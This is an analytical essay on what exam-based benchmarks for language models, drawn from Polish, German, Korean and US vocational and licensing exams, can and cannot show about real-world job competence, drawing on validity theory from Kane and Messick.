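# From exam success to real-world competence: what examination benchmarks for language models cannot establish about practical skills

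## How exams for people become tests for language models

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text that a user supplies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. To find out what a model can do, researchers give it a fixed set of questions or tasks, called a benchmark, and count the successes. Good questions are slow and expensive to write, and examining boards have written them for decades. Many benchmarks therefore borrow questions from school-leaving papers, university tests, and the exams that admit people to an occupation. An examination benchmark is a benchmark made of questions from such exams.

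Language models have done well on exams written for people for some time. In a chapter for the OECD, Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman list studies from 2023 in which OpenAI's GPT-4 passed US licensing exams in accounting and law. GPT-4 also scored 20 points above the passing mark on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. When a person passes such an exam, employers and the public assume that the person can do the work, at least at a beginner's level. Whether the same assumption is justified for a model depends on what the exam was designed to show and how much of the exam the benchmark keeps.

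### What a vocational exam certifies

A vocational exam qualifies a person for an occupation. It usually has a written test, with written or multiple-choice answers, and a performance test, in which candidates do a task and examiners grade the result, how they do it, or both. The exam is supposed to establish competence, meaning the ability to do the occupation's tasks to the required standard, reliably and under working conditions.

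The legal effect of passing an exam varies. Only people with a licence may practise a licensed occupation and carry out its protected activities. A certificate gives its holder a protected title that signals minimum competence, but people without the title may do the same work. Governments, or regulators they appoint, oversee licences, while professional associations and chambers of industry can also run certificates. In the European Union 43% of workers held a licence or certificate in 2015, and in the United States 28% did in 2013, according to research that Staneva and colleagues cite.

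Exam developers usually begin with a job analysis. They survey experienced practitioners about the main activities of the occupation and the knowledge, skills and abilities these require, and they consult laws, textbooks and course outlines. They use the findings to draw up a blueprint, a plan that sets the exam's topics, the weight of each topic, the question formats and the difficulty. Practitioners often help write the questions. On a licensing exam, the pass mark, or cut score, represents minimum competence, the level below which the public needs protection from the candidate. On some exams, the pass mark is simply a percentage of correct answers, such as 60%.

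Most of this care goes into one kind of evidence for an exam's validity, meaning the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of its scores. Staneva and colleagues observe that job analyses and blueprints apparently aim to match the content of the test to the content of the occupation, rather than to show that high scorers also do well on some other measure. The argument from a pass to competence therefore assumes that somebody who can handle the exam's sample of the job can probably handle the rest. If part of that sample is removed, the argument loses whatever support that part provided.

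In the United States, the states pass licensing laws and typically leave the exams to professional associations, which set up agencies to develop them. Fewer than 60 occupations are regulated in all 50 states, while more than 1,000 are regulated in at least one. Germany and Poland have national rules, which makes it easier to see how much each part of an exam counts.

### The German and Polish exams

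The usual way into a German vocational occupation is dual training. An apprentice signs a contract with a firm, works there for pay and attends a vocational school for the theory. The final exam takes place before a board of at least three people, including representatives of employers, employees and vocational teachers. According to DIHK, the umbrella body of the chambers of industry and commerce, the chambers' boards hold about 350,000 final exams a year. The model exam rules of the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB), *Musterprüfungsordnung für die Durchführung von Abschluss- und Umschulungsprüfungen* (2025), require the board to establish whether the candidate has acquired *berufliche Handlungsfähigkeit*, roughly the capacity to act in the occupation. This goes beyond knowledge to include planning and carrying out work independently and judging the result, according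 to Eurydice's *Assessment in vocational upper secondary education* (2025), a description of the German system on the European Commission's education platform.

The cutting machinist, who turns, mills and grinds metal parts, is a good example. Training takes three and a half years, and the *Verordnung über die Berufsausbildung Zerspanungsmechaniker/Zerspanungsmechanikerin* (2018) divides the exam into two parts. Part 1 takes place before the end of the second year and consists of one complex work task of at most eight hours, including up to 90 minutes of written questions and up to ten minutes of conversation. Part 2 has a work order and three written papers. For the work order, the apprentice may carry out a real job in the firm within 15 hours, document it and discuss it with the examiners for up to half an hour. Alternatively, the apprentice does a set task of 14 hours, and examiners observe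 the six hours spent carrying it out. The written papers cover order analysis, production technology, and economics and social studies, and together last at most five hours.

Part 1 counts for 40% of the final result and Part 2 for 60%. The work order makes up half of Part 2, and the three papers make up the other half, or 30% of the final result. A candidate needs at least the grade "sufficient" in the work order and, separately, in the three papers taken together, so high marks in the papers cannot make up for a failed work order.

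The written and practical parts also differ in how far they are standardised. According to FIM-Portal, a German catalogue of public services, candidates across the country sit the written part on the same day at the same time, and usually take the practical or oral part on another day. A central office, PAL, supplies many of the tasks. IHK Region Stuttgart's *Welcome to the English PAL website* describes PAL as a joint institution of the chambers since 1948 that develops industrial and technical exam questions and whose customers include all 79 chambers.

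In Poland, the Central Examination Board (CKE) directs the vocational exam system. Each occupation has one or two qualifications, and candidates take a separate exam for each. CKE's *Informator o egzaminie zawodowym* (2023), its guide for candidates, sets out the rules. The written part is a 60-minute computer test with 40 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one right answer. The pass mark is 50%, or 20 right answers. Someone who guessed every answer would get ten right on average and would reach 20 about six times in 10,000 attempts.

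The practical part lasts between 120 and 240 minutes, depending on the qualification, and its pass mark is 75%. The candidate works at an equipped station and delivers a product, a service or a set of documents. Where the outcome is a product or a service, one examiner watches six candidates and grades the way they work as well as what they make. Candidates must reach both pass marks. For those who do, the board computes the result as

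W = 0.3 × W_p + 0.7 × W_pr

where W_p is the written score and W_pr the practical score. Someone with 40 right answers and 74% on the practical task therefore fails. The board exempts winners and finalists of approved subject competitions from the written part and credits them with 100% for it; that exemption does not extend to the practical part. A pass brings a certificate for the one qualification, and a full vocational diploma requires certificates for all the qualifications in the occupation plus the matching level of schooling.

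Both countries restrict who can sit the exam. German apprentices must have completed their training period, or be within about two months of its end, and must submit a record of their training. External candidates in Germany normally must show that they have worked in the occupation for at least one and a half times as long as the training lasts. In Poland, external candidates must document at least two years of education or work in the occupation. Examiners can therefore assume that candidates already have a good deal of practice.

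### From exam paper to benchmark

Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues (2025) turned Polish exams, including vocational ones, into LLMzSzŁ, a benchmark of almost 19,000 closed questions. The name is short for the Polish for "LLMs behind the school desk".

Jassem and colleagues downloaded question papers and answer keys from the examination board's public archive, extracted the text and matched each question to its key. They left out subjects with few single-answer questions because the yield would not have justified the effort. The remaining vocational subjects were arts, mechanics (with mining and metallurgy) and agriculture (with forestry), so the format of the papers determined which occupations the benchmark covers. Because the archive is public, a model may have seen a paper during training, possibly along with the key, whereas an apprentice sits an unseen paper. Jassem and colleagues therefore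 recorded publication dates so that users can score a model separately on questions newer than the model.

The next step was to keep only closed questions with one right answer. This removes nothing from the Polish written part, where all 40 questions already have that form, but it removes a lot from other exams. Staneva and colleagues give an example from a German exam for office management assistants, in which the candidate analyses data on complaints, then drafts an e-mail to a line manager that explains the findings and proposes solutions. A multiple-choice filter removes the drafting and keeps, at best, a question about which e-mail is correct. Selecting by format also distorts the balance of topics in the exam blueprint. If the questions on one topic mostly need long answers, that topic shrinks or disappears, whatever weight the job analysis gave it.

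The benchmark's makers then removed questions that depend on pictures, charts or other material they could not process. In a manual trade, reading such material can be part of the work. A machinist, for example, spends part of the day reading technical drawings. A text-only question about the same fault or part tests something different, because the person who wrote it has already looked at the object and described what matters. Many current models accept images, so a new benchmark could keep these questions. The model would then have to interpret the picture itself, though someone else would still have chosen it.

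Jassem and colleagues' benchmark leaves out the practical part of the exam. They do not discuss this part, and it would not have fitted their format, in which every item is a question with four options. Yet it accounts for 70% of the Polish result and has the higher pass mark. Without it, the benchmark does not test handling tools and materials, working in a safe order, noticing and correcting a mistake partway through, or finishing on time. In one form of the board's practical task, the only outcome is documentation that the candidate produces on a computer, and a model with access to the right software could at least attempt it. A multiple-choice benchmark omits that task along with welding and milling, because grading it requires an examiner with a scoring sheet rather than just an answer key.

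The model receives what remains as a prompt, which is the text it continues. In the Polish benchmark, the prompt announces a sample exam question from a single-choice test, gives the question and four lettered options, and ends with the words "The correct answer:". The model receives each question separately. Nothing in this procedure corresponds to a human candidate's one-hour limit for 40 questions, freedom to go back and change an answer, or need to ration attention.

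Scoring can work in two ways. Jassem and colleagues used probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so a program can read off the probability of each option and take the largest as the model's choice:

choice = the option a in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(a | prompt)

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's most probable option matches the answer key. This method takes little compute and leaves no doubt about which option to count, but the model never writes an answer. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.28 and the others slightly less gets the same credit as one that gives it 0.97, and neither can abstain. The letter assigned to the right answer can also matter. Mistral Large, which scored highest in the Polish study, tended to go wrong when the right answer was B.

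The other way is to let the model write a reply and have a program, or a second model, extract the chosen option. The model can then reason in writing before it decides, which is closer to how people use it and often helps with calculations. However, the score then depends partly on whether the model follows the requested format and whether the extraction works. Both methods grade only the final choice, whereas an examiner at a workstation would also mark down a candidate who reached the right result by a dangerous route.

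The last step is to compare the model's results with people's, and it is easy to compare figures that measure different things. For the vocational papers, Jassem and colleagues report an average accuracy of 62.93% for Mistral Large next to a human figure of 82.51%. The human figure is the share of examinees who passed, so it does not mean that people answered more questions correctly. Comparing the model's accuracy with the 50% pass mark makes more sense, but the board grades each candidate on one paper at a time, and a model can average above 50% over many papers and still fail several of them.

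The pass mark is one part of a larger set of exam rules. A Polish candidate can miss half the written questions and still pass that part, partly because a practical test with a 75% threshold follows. Under the German model rules from BIBB, the pass mark on a purely multiple-choice paper can even depend on the other candidates' scores. If at least 100 people take the same paper, a score no more than 10% below the average of the first-time candidates is also enough to pass, provided it reaches 45% of the available points. Applying that rule to a model requires the human scores from the same sitting.

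Suppose a model gets at least half of the remaining questions right. That result shows how it chooses among printed options. Concluding that the model is competent requires extrapolation, the step from performance on a test to performance outside it. Here, the extrapolation is first from the text-only questions to the whole exam, including the performance test, and then from the whole exam to ordinary working days. For people, the admission rules and the practical part support much of this extrapolation, but for a model there is only the score. How far does a passing score on the closed, text-only questions of a vocational exam support the conclusion that the model, or a machine built around it, can do the tasks of that occupation to the required standard, reliably and under working conditions?

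## What benchmark authors conclude from exam scores, and what they decline to conclude

The people who build examination benchmarks know which questions they kept and which they threw away, but they disagree widely about what to conclude from the scores. Some read a pass as a sign that a model is ready for a job. Others claim only that the model has professional knowledge, or only that it can answer questions of a certain kind. Jassem and colleagues, who built the Polish benchmark, decline to draw any conclusion about real-world skill.

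### Hypotheses and limits in the Polish benchmark

LLMzSzŁ covers four types of exam and 154 domains. The school exams supply only five subjects, so vocational qualifications must account for nearly all of the domains. Jassem and colleagues tested several dozen open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its almost 19,000 questions. Mistral Large did best, answering 67.17% correctly, just ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with 66.59%. Random guessing would score about 25%. The newest model in the comparison came out in August 2024, so current models would probably score much higher.

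Jassem and colleagues write in their introduction that vocational exams allow hypotheses about models' competences for particular professions. They list six: applying knowledge in real professional situations, solving real-life tasks, knowing an industry's regulations and safety standards, competence in the latest technology, communication skills, and organising work. In their limitations section, however, they call it an open question how far skill at solving tests carries over to real-life situations. They write that measuring a model's real-world competence in the skills vocational exams cover would require an embodied agent, a system that senses and acts through a body. Building one was not feasible at the time, so they "deliberately refrained from drawing conclusions in this area".

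The two passages are compatible, since a hypothesis is only something to test. But the paper doesn't test these hypotheses, and a reader who stops after the introduction could easily mistake the list for a description of what the benchmark measures. Closed questions come closest to measuring the item on regulations and safety standards, because a model can be asked for a rule directly, and a right answer is a direct sample of that knowledge unless it was a lucky guess. For communication skills, the model can at most be asked to pick the best of four replies to a customer, without having to hold the conversation.

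The demand for an embodied agent makes sense for felling a tree or turning a shaft, but it is too strong for some other vocational tasks, such as the Polish practical tasks whose only outcome is documentation. Even where it makes sense, if a robot that uses a language model ruins a workpiece, the fault may lie with the gripper, the camera or the model's plan, and examiners would have to separate these before judging the model. As Jassem and colleagues phrase it, the open question concerns any examinee, including people. Researchers can study it in people without a robot, by comparing the same candidates' written and practical results.

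Jassem and colleagues also looked at which questions Mistral Large got wrong. It struggled most with calculations, doing worst where the options contained numbers, or where the question contained words such as "cost" and "calculate" or units such as millimetres and hectares. Vocational exams were the hardest type, and an exam on protecting and managing forest resources stood out. These results are more useful than the overall score for judging whether a model could help a forester or a machinist. But part of the weakness may come from the scoring method, under which the model could not write out any working before answering.

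### Pass rates beside accuracies

Jassem and colleagues print pass rates beside the models' vocational scores because the public data contain no average scores for these exams. For the school exams, the same column does hold average scores. The vocational figures, averaged over 2015 to 2023, look like this:

| Vocational exams | Mistral Large, right answers | Examinees who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture and forestry | 57.93% | 91.85% |
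| Arts | 76.70% | 82.77% |
| Mechanics, mining and metallurgy | 55.70% | 72.94% |

In the first row, the human figure is the share of candidates who passed, while the model's is the share of questions it answered correctly, so the 34-point gap between them is not a human lead. If 100 candidates each answered 58% of the questions correctly, all of them would pass and the human column would show 100%, although they knew exactly as much as the model. If each answered 48% correctly, the column would show zero. Something like this seems to have happened in the arts exams, where the pass rate was 100% in 2021, 76.53% in 2022 and zero in 2023, while the models scored about as well in 2023 as in earlier years. Presumably the 2023 candidates still answered many questions correctly.

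It is also unclear whether the human pass figures cover only the written part or the whole exam. Jassem and colleagues define a pass as at least 50 points, the threshold for the written part, but describe the public data as the overall number of passes. If the figures cover the whole exam, they include a practical test that no model took. A fair comparison would need the human score on each written question, or at least the average score on each paper. Without those, one could compare the share of papers on which a model reaches 50% with the human pass rate.

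Jassem and colleagues use the pass rates more defensibly when they ask whether models score lower in years when fewer people pass, since a correlation does not require both figures to be in the same unit. Mistral Large's yearly score had a correlation with the pass rate of 0.64 in mechanics, mining and metallurgy and 0.05 in agriculture and forestry. Both correlations are weak evidence because each is based on at most nine years of data.

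Their results lead them to suggest that exam boards could use models to check papers before publication, not that models could replace workers. To try this out, they looked for questions on which a model gave the official answer a very low probability. One of these, from a 2018 exam on organising vehicle maintenance, asked which customers a loyalty programme is for. The official answer was insolvent customers, but the correct answer was strategic customers. This use of a benchmark doesn't depend on whether exam scores predict skill in a workshop, because the job itself is to answer and check exam questions.

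### Certificates as a sign of readiness for work

Noever and Ciolino (2023), in *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset*, took almost the opposite view. They began with a thought experiment about what an employer would do with ChatGPT's résumé at a job interview. Then they gave multiple-choice questions for 1,149 professional certifications to two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now obsolete. They describe the benchmark as emphasising "vocational readiness rather than academic performance". With a pass mark of 70%, they report passes in about 39% of the certifications.

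Noever and Ciolino covered many certifications, but with few questions for each. About 1,100 of the exams were practice exams, with 5,197 questions in total, or fewer than five each. The remaining 49 were what they call synthetic tests, with 940 questions, or about 19 each. Their description suggests that a language model wrote the synthetic questions in one session and answered them in another.

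Many of the scores in their appendix are 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, as one would expect from tests of four questions. On such a test, a model passes if it gets three right. If the model has the same probability p of answering each question correctly, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

For p = 0.55 this comes to 0.39. So a model that could answer 55% of the questions in every field, and so fell short of the 70% standard in all of them, would still pass 39% of the four-question tests, which is the share that Noever and Ciolino report. On an exam of 100 questions, the same model would reach 70% only once or twice in a thousand attempts. The real tests varied in length, and the models surely knew some fields better than others, so the calculation does not prove that the passes were luck. But the number of passes cannot show whether a model has real strengths in hundreds of fields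 or is mediocre in all of them.

The individual results vary widely accordingly. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 86% on exam CS0 001 from the industry association CompTIA and 22% on CS0 002. It scored 70% and 50% on two versions of the same Amazon certificate for cloud architects. An employer who relied on these scores would hire or reject the same applicant depending on which few questions were asked.

In their abstract, Noever and Ciolino highlight a score of 100% on the exam for the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP), a certificate for people who test computer systems by attacking them. They point out that recruiters reward the certificate with substantially higher pay. However, the real OSCP exam is practical. Candidates have about a day to break into computers on a test network, and then they write a report on how they did it. The benchmark contained only multiple-choice questions,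 so the model did not take the real exam. The appendix does not list the OSCP among its perfect scores for practice exams, which suggests that the questions may have come from the synthetic set.

The models also did well on tests for wine sommeliers, beer tasters and readers of body language. Noever and Ciolino recognise that a model relies on "acquired knowledge, not direct experience", yet they conclude that it has some capability for sensory evaluation in conversation. A simpler explanation is that these tests do not involve tasting anything. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not smell wine, so its pass is good evidence that someone can pass the test without being able to smell wine.

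They give a reason for reading certificates as readiness: a certification gives an employer confidence that a new hire has the training to work competently in a field. As an account of human applicants, this is reasonable. A person who passes usually took a course or spent months practising, and the employer is relying on that as much as on the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed "without preparation", as Noever and Ciolino stress in the case of a US exam for sellers of financial products, the Series 6. They mean it as praise, but preparation is much of what makes the certificate informative. (They also set the model's score of 70% beside a human pass rate of 58%, the same mismatch as in the Polish table. On the related Series 7 exam, the model scored 40%.)

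They question whether multiple-choice exams suit these models and say further work should find out. They also call for more tests based on experience, so that a model gains less from repeating its training data.

### Official pass marks without the whole exam

Korean researchers avoided several of these problems in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They built a benchmark, KMMLU-Pro, from the exams for 14 licensed professions, including physicians, pharmacists, patent attorneys and customs brokers. It has 2,822 questions, with 109 to 288 for each licence. They took nearly all the questions from the most recent year's official papers and applied the official rules for passing. Most of these rules require at least 40% in every subject and 60% on average.

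Applying the exams' pass rules changes how the models compare. OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy, 78.09%, and passed ten exams, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the mode that reasons at length before answering, had 77.70% and passed twelve. Three other models scored over 85% on the pharmacists' exam but failed it because they missed the minimum score in the subject that covers Korean law. An average hides this kind of gap, and a pharmacist who knows the drugs but not the rules for dispensing them can endanger customers. No model passed the exams for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents, or for public accountants. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well pass.

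But the benchmark applies the official pass marks to only part of each exam. Hong and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions. When a question had an image, human annotators described the image in words or, if they could not, removed the question. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully reproduce the exams for licences that rely heavily on images. Many of the professions also have a second or third stage with written answers, which the benchmark leaves out. The lawyers' exam has no fixed pass mark because only a certain proportion of the top candidates pass, so Hong and colleagues used the usual cut-off of about 54%.

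A detailed table of results marks passing scores as the model obtaining the licence. This overstates the result where an exam has later stages, because a human candidate with the same score would only have qualified for the next exam.

Benchmark authors mostly conclude that exam scores reflect professional knowledge, and they have good evidence for this. One paper compared its questions, taken from Korean professional exams, with a Korean translation of an English-language benchmark. In medicine, where the facts are much the same everywhere, models scored similarly on both. In law, they did much worse on the Korean exams. Because the scores reflect the difference between American and Korean law, they measure something real about what a model knows.

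Elsewhere, Hong and colleagues use broader terms, such as "industrial practicality" and the practical strengths of each model. The second benchmark in their paper, KMMLU-Redux, has 2,587 questions from 100 technical qualifications, which are open only to people with a bachelor's degree or at least nine years of experience in industry. Their sample question asks when a factory must test a sample of its products because testing all of them is impossible. The right answer is the average lifespan of vacuum tubes, since a tube that burns out in a test can't be sold. The question is practical in the sense that a quality engineer has to understand this point. But the engineer's job is to notice that a delivery needs such a test, choose the sample, run the test and decide what to do with the shipment, and the question already raises the need for a sample test. In their limitations section, Hong and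 colleagues accept that the benchmark "cannot fully assess all aspects of professional competence".

### Claims limited to one kind of question

For *AGIEval* (2023), Zhong, Cui and colleagues collected questions from admission tests such as the American SAT and the Chinese Gaokao, and reported models' results alongside those of average and top human candidates. They warned that the questions and the human scores do not fully represent the skills and knowledge of the people who sit these exams. A model that matches the top 1% of SAT candidates has matched them only on what the SAT tests, and those candidates have many other skills that it does not test.

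Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) included a similar limit in the main finding of *Humanity's Last Exam*. Their benchmark resembles an exam, but its 2,500 very hard questions were written for it by specialists rather than taken from an existing exam. Each question has a single answer that a program can check. The best models did badly when the benchmark was published, and Phan and colleagues reported a gap between models and human experts "on closed-ended academic questions", without claiming that experts are better at research or at their jobs.

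This limit guards against concluding from low scores in early 2025 that models were useless to scientists, or from later high scores that models could replace them. Others who describe the work tend to leave it out. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of benchmarks and agents, presents the same test as a tool for assessing true academic reasoning, on which only "genuine deep academic understanding" can lead to success. Phan and colleagues' abstract supports a weaker claim, that the questions have clear answers which a quick internet search will not find. The difficulty of the questions does not establish whether a model needs deep understanding to answer them correctly.

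### How often benchmark papers offer evidence

These papers are only a few examples, chosen because they deal with exams. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability that a benchmark is supposed to measure. The team filtered about 46,000 articles using keywords, an automated screening and a manual check, and 29 experts then answered a set of questions about each remaining paper.

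A review of benchmark papers found that 53.4% presented some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Even an argument that the design captured users' intentions better counted as evidence. Only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the comparison that matters most for judging whether exam results carry over to a job. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working query for a given database. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, though these would have been useful for tests with only four questions.

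These percentages are approximate. When reviewers went through 46 of the papers a second time, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference publication. The figures cover all kinds of benchmarks. Of these, 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources, but Bean and colleagues do not report how many of those offered evidence of validity.

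Bean and colleagues recommend new questions over reused ones, because a reused exam carries over decisions that its writers made for human candidates. In a mathematics exam without calculators, for example, the writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam is therefore weak evidence of how it handles the awkward numbers that are usual outside exams. Human exams also rarely ask the same question in several wordings, because a person who knows the answer will normally recognise it. Language models can change their answer when the wording changes, so it would be worthwhile to test them on several versions of a question.

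### The case for exams

Following that advice is expensive because experts must write new questions, and Hong and colleagues make a good case for exams on this ground. Their 23 annotators turned the official papers into a clean data set in eight working days, for about $14,000. The annotators did not need to be lawyers or physicians, because the government had already supplied the answers. Jassem and colleagues could process the vocational papers with simple scripts. No other source offers questions on so many occupations, from law to forestry, in a country's own language and under its own laws, at a similar cost.

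Specialists also wrote and checked the questions, which gives some assurance of quality even though they missed the problem with the loyalty programme. Quality also depends heavily on where a benchmark's questions come from. Hong and colleagues examined the older Korean benchmark KMMLU, whose makers had collected exam questions from websites, and found errors in 7.66% of it. Some questions referred to a missing table or figure, and a few contained their own answer. Questions taken from official exam papers avoid most of these problems.

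Exams are also dated, so a benchmark can guard against memorisation by using exams newer than the model. New exams appear every year, and Hong and colleagues promise to update KMMLU-Pro annually. This protection is good but incomplete, because a new exam may reuse old questions. In KMMLU, about 5% of the test questions were duplicates, many of them shared between related exams. Hong and colleagues searched KMMLU and a large collection of web text for overlaps with KMMLU-Pro and found none.

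Cheap, broad, well-written and recent questions help measure knowledge, because they make it more likely that a model scoring 80% has the knowledge to answer about 80% of the questions in such exams. They don't show that the model would use this knowledge at the right moment on a job, where nobody has written the question down, and a larger or newer exam benchmark wouldn't show this either.

Exam scores also have a more modest use as a filter. Hong and colleagues argue that before anyone employs a model as a legal assistant, they should make sure that it meets the standards of professional certification. Failing the exam is then a reason not to use the model, although passing does not establish competence. This is sensible only when the failure reflects missing knowledge, which is not always the case. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 58% on KMMLU-Pro with instructions in English and 29% with instructions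 in Korean, although the exam questions were the same. Hong and colleagues noticed that the Llama 4 models ignored the requested format and ended their replies with an English phrase of their own, which probably caused the scoring program to miss many answers. A law firm that used only the Korean instructions would have rejected the model for ignorance of the law, when much of the low score was probably due to the format of its replies.

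## Why a correct answer need not mean the ability to do the task

Exam answers alone do not establish that a model can do a job. Specialists in testing have asked since the 1950s what justifies inferring competence from exam answers when the candidates are human. Philosophers have debated for about as long the related question of whether knowing the facts of a craft amounts to being able to practise it. Both debates began as debates about people and need some adjustment before they apply to a machine.

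### From an answer to a decision

Michael Kane, who directed research at the US National Conference of Bar Examiners, split the reasoning behind a test into four inferences, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* defines. Scoring turns what a candidate did into a number. Generalisation treats that number as a sign of how the candidate would do across all the tasks the test could have set. Extrapolation extends this to performance in the real world, and the final inference goes from there to a decision, such as granting a licence. *Validation of educational assessments* points out that any of these steps may be unjustified. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts the scheme to machine learning and repeats Kane's comparison with a bridge, where the strength of the other spans doesn't help if one gives way.

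Generalisation concerns only performance on tests, while extrapolation extends to what Kane calls the target domain. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* describes this domain as including tasks in further study and employment that no exam would set.

For a large benchmark, generalisation is often the strongest span. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly chosen question from some big pool correctly. Its score on N such questions will typically miss p by about

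√(p(1 − p) / N)

For p = 0.67, the standard error is 7.4 percentage points on a Polish written paper with 40 questions, but only about a third of a point on a benchmark with 19,000. Researchers can therefore estimate a model's score more precisely than an examining board can estimate a candidate's. The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample and that the model has not met them before. Freiesleben and Zezulka list both among their conditions for generalisation, and a model that trained on old exam papers violates the second. Even if both conditions hold, a larger N only makes the estimate for exam questions more precise, without adding information about how the model would perform on workpieces.

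Two of Kane's terms can mislead because other researchers use them differently. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), an early application of Kane's scheme to language models, warns that researchers in the field mostly use "generalisation" for a property of a model, whereas Kane uses it for a conclusion that people draw from a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka use "extrapolation" more narrowly than Kane, for the step from one benchmark to others, and call the step from benchmarks to the task itself "conceptualisation".

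One of Freiesleben and Zezulka's case studies shows how much can go wrong even on the shorter step. For years, researchers compared image-recognition programs on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. When a team rebuilt the collection by the original method, the programs did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence about which program is better and much weaker evidence about how often a program will be right. Competence is a claim about the level of performance, so a workshop owner gains little from knowing that one model outranks another if both would ruin the part.

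### Drilling one hole

Suppose a machinist's written paper asks how fast a drill should turn. The formula is

n = 1000v / (πd)

where v is the cutting speed in metres per minute, d is the diameter of the drill in millimetres and n is the number of revolutions per minute. In one revolution, a point on the drill's rim travels πd millimetres, and the factor of 1,000 converts metres to millimetres. For v = 25 and d = 10, the answer is about 796. The wrong options would probably match common slips, such as 1,592 for a candidate who used the radius, or 2,500 for one who forgot π.

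A candidate who answers 796 gets the point, whether they did the calculation or remembered the question from an old paper. A tester can largely fix this weakness in the scoring by changing the numbers. At 32 metres per minute and 8.5 millimetres, for example, the answer is about 1,198. If a model gets a few dozen such variants right, there is little reason to doubt that it can do this calculation, and it is safe to generalise to similar questions.

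In the workshop, the machinist has to find v and d by reading the size of the hole from a drawing, identifying the material and looking up a cutting speed, which tables usually give as a range. The machine may not offer 796 revolutions per minute. On an older drilling machine with stepped pulleys, the nearest choices might be 620 and 900. At 620, the rim of the drill bit moves at 19.5 metres per minute, and a sharp bit will still make a good hole. The calculation matters, because at ten times the speed the bit would soon burn, but the job tolerates quite a large error in it.

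Other parts of the job leave less room for error. The machinist has to clamp the plate so that it can't spin with the drill, leave room underneath for the point to come through, and mark the centre so that the drill doesn't wander. At 796 revolutions per minute and a feed of 0.15 millimetres per revolution, the drill advances 119 millimetres per minute, so it takes about ten seconds to cut through a 20-millimetre plate. During that time the machinist feels the resistance through the lever, backs the drill out to clear the chips, and listens for chatter, a vibration between tool and metal that spoils the hole and can break the drill. The drill tends to grab as it comes through the far side, so the machinist eases the pressure just before it does. If the plate comes loose and the machinist is half a second late in stopping the machine, the drill makes another six or seven turns.

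How much of this matters depends on what the score is used to decide. If a machinist asks a model for the drilling speed and then drills the hole, the model does almost the same thing in the workshop as in the exam, so little extrapolation is needed. If a factory wants the model to direct a robot at the drill, the exam tests almost none of what could go wrong. The decision also needs its own justification. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, ask whether the rule for acting on a score reflects the good and bad consequences of the action. An error rate that is acceptable when mistakes only break drills may be unacceptable when they could injure someone.

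*Validation of educational assessments* counts a realistic test setting as one kind of evidence for extrapolation to real practice, but even a very realistic setting may not be enough. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* describes a test in which people prepare a working surgical robot, the da Vinci Xi, while raters complete a checklist. It rates the support for extrapolation as partial, and recommends the results for guiding trainees but finds that they do not yet justify accreditation. A written question about spindle speed is much less realistic than this test, which used the real machine.

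### What human candidates bring with them

Examining boards still have good reason to ask people about spindle speed. Most of the support for inferring practical skill from a correct answer comes from outside the written exam. An apprentice who answers 796 also has hands, ears, years of training and a practical exam to pass, and a language model has none of these.

Kane describes a similar division of labour for American lawyers in *The Role of Licensure Tests*, published in The Bar Examiner. Candidates for the bar must complete a legal education and pass an exam. A course can last years and include projects that take months, but its standards differ between teachers and schools. An exam takes a day or two and applies the same standard to everyone, but covers fewer skills. Kane writes that the two together provide stronger assurance than either would alone. He calls the competencies that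 the exam tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective practice. A lawyer who doesn't know contract law puts clients at risk, but a lawyer may know it and still negotiate poorly.

He also explains that skills in a licensing exam must be critical to good practice, and that examiners must be able to measure them fairly and consistently. The second requirement favours knowledge and judgement over complex performances. Examiners also pay little attention to routine performances, because these reveal little about a candidate. No written paper tests whether a candidate can tell a tight vice from a loose one, since practically every apprentice can. A machine might lack this ability, and the exam would not reveal the problem because its writers never expected such a candidate.

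Performance tests can also mislead, because people's performance varies a lot from task to task, even between similar tasks. Kane cites an attempt by American medical examiners to grade students at the bedside. After three years, they found that two observers who watched the same student with different patients agreed no more often than chance would predict. A performance test may therefore closely resemble the job and still give a poor estimate of how the candidate will do next time. Written exams sample many questions reliably but are much less like the job.

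However, this is a weak reason to use a written exam for drilling. Kane says that direct assessment works best in narrow, well-defined fields, such as operating a particular kind of equipment. A tester can have a candidate drill fifty holes in a morning and measure them all, but there is no equivalent test in law.

Researchers who study licensing exams cannot observe how well people who failed would have done the job, because only those who pass may practise. A tester can, however, put a language model that failed the written exam in control of a simulated drill and measure how it performs. Researchers studying people must use the candidates they can observe to estimate how well written scores predict hands-on performance, and most of those candidates learned the theory and the practice together. A correlation that arises from this shared training need not hold for a system that learned only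 from text.

### Omitted skills and misleading points

In *Validity* (1989), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American testing organisation ETS, named two general threats to interpreting a test score. A test may leave out important parts of the ability it is supposed to measure, which he called construct underrepresentation. Scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to that ability, which he called construct-irrelevant variance.

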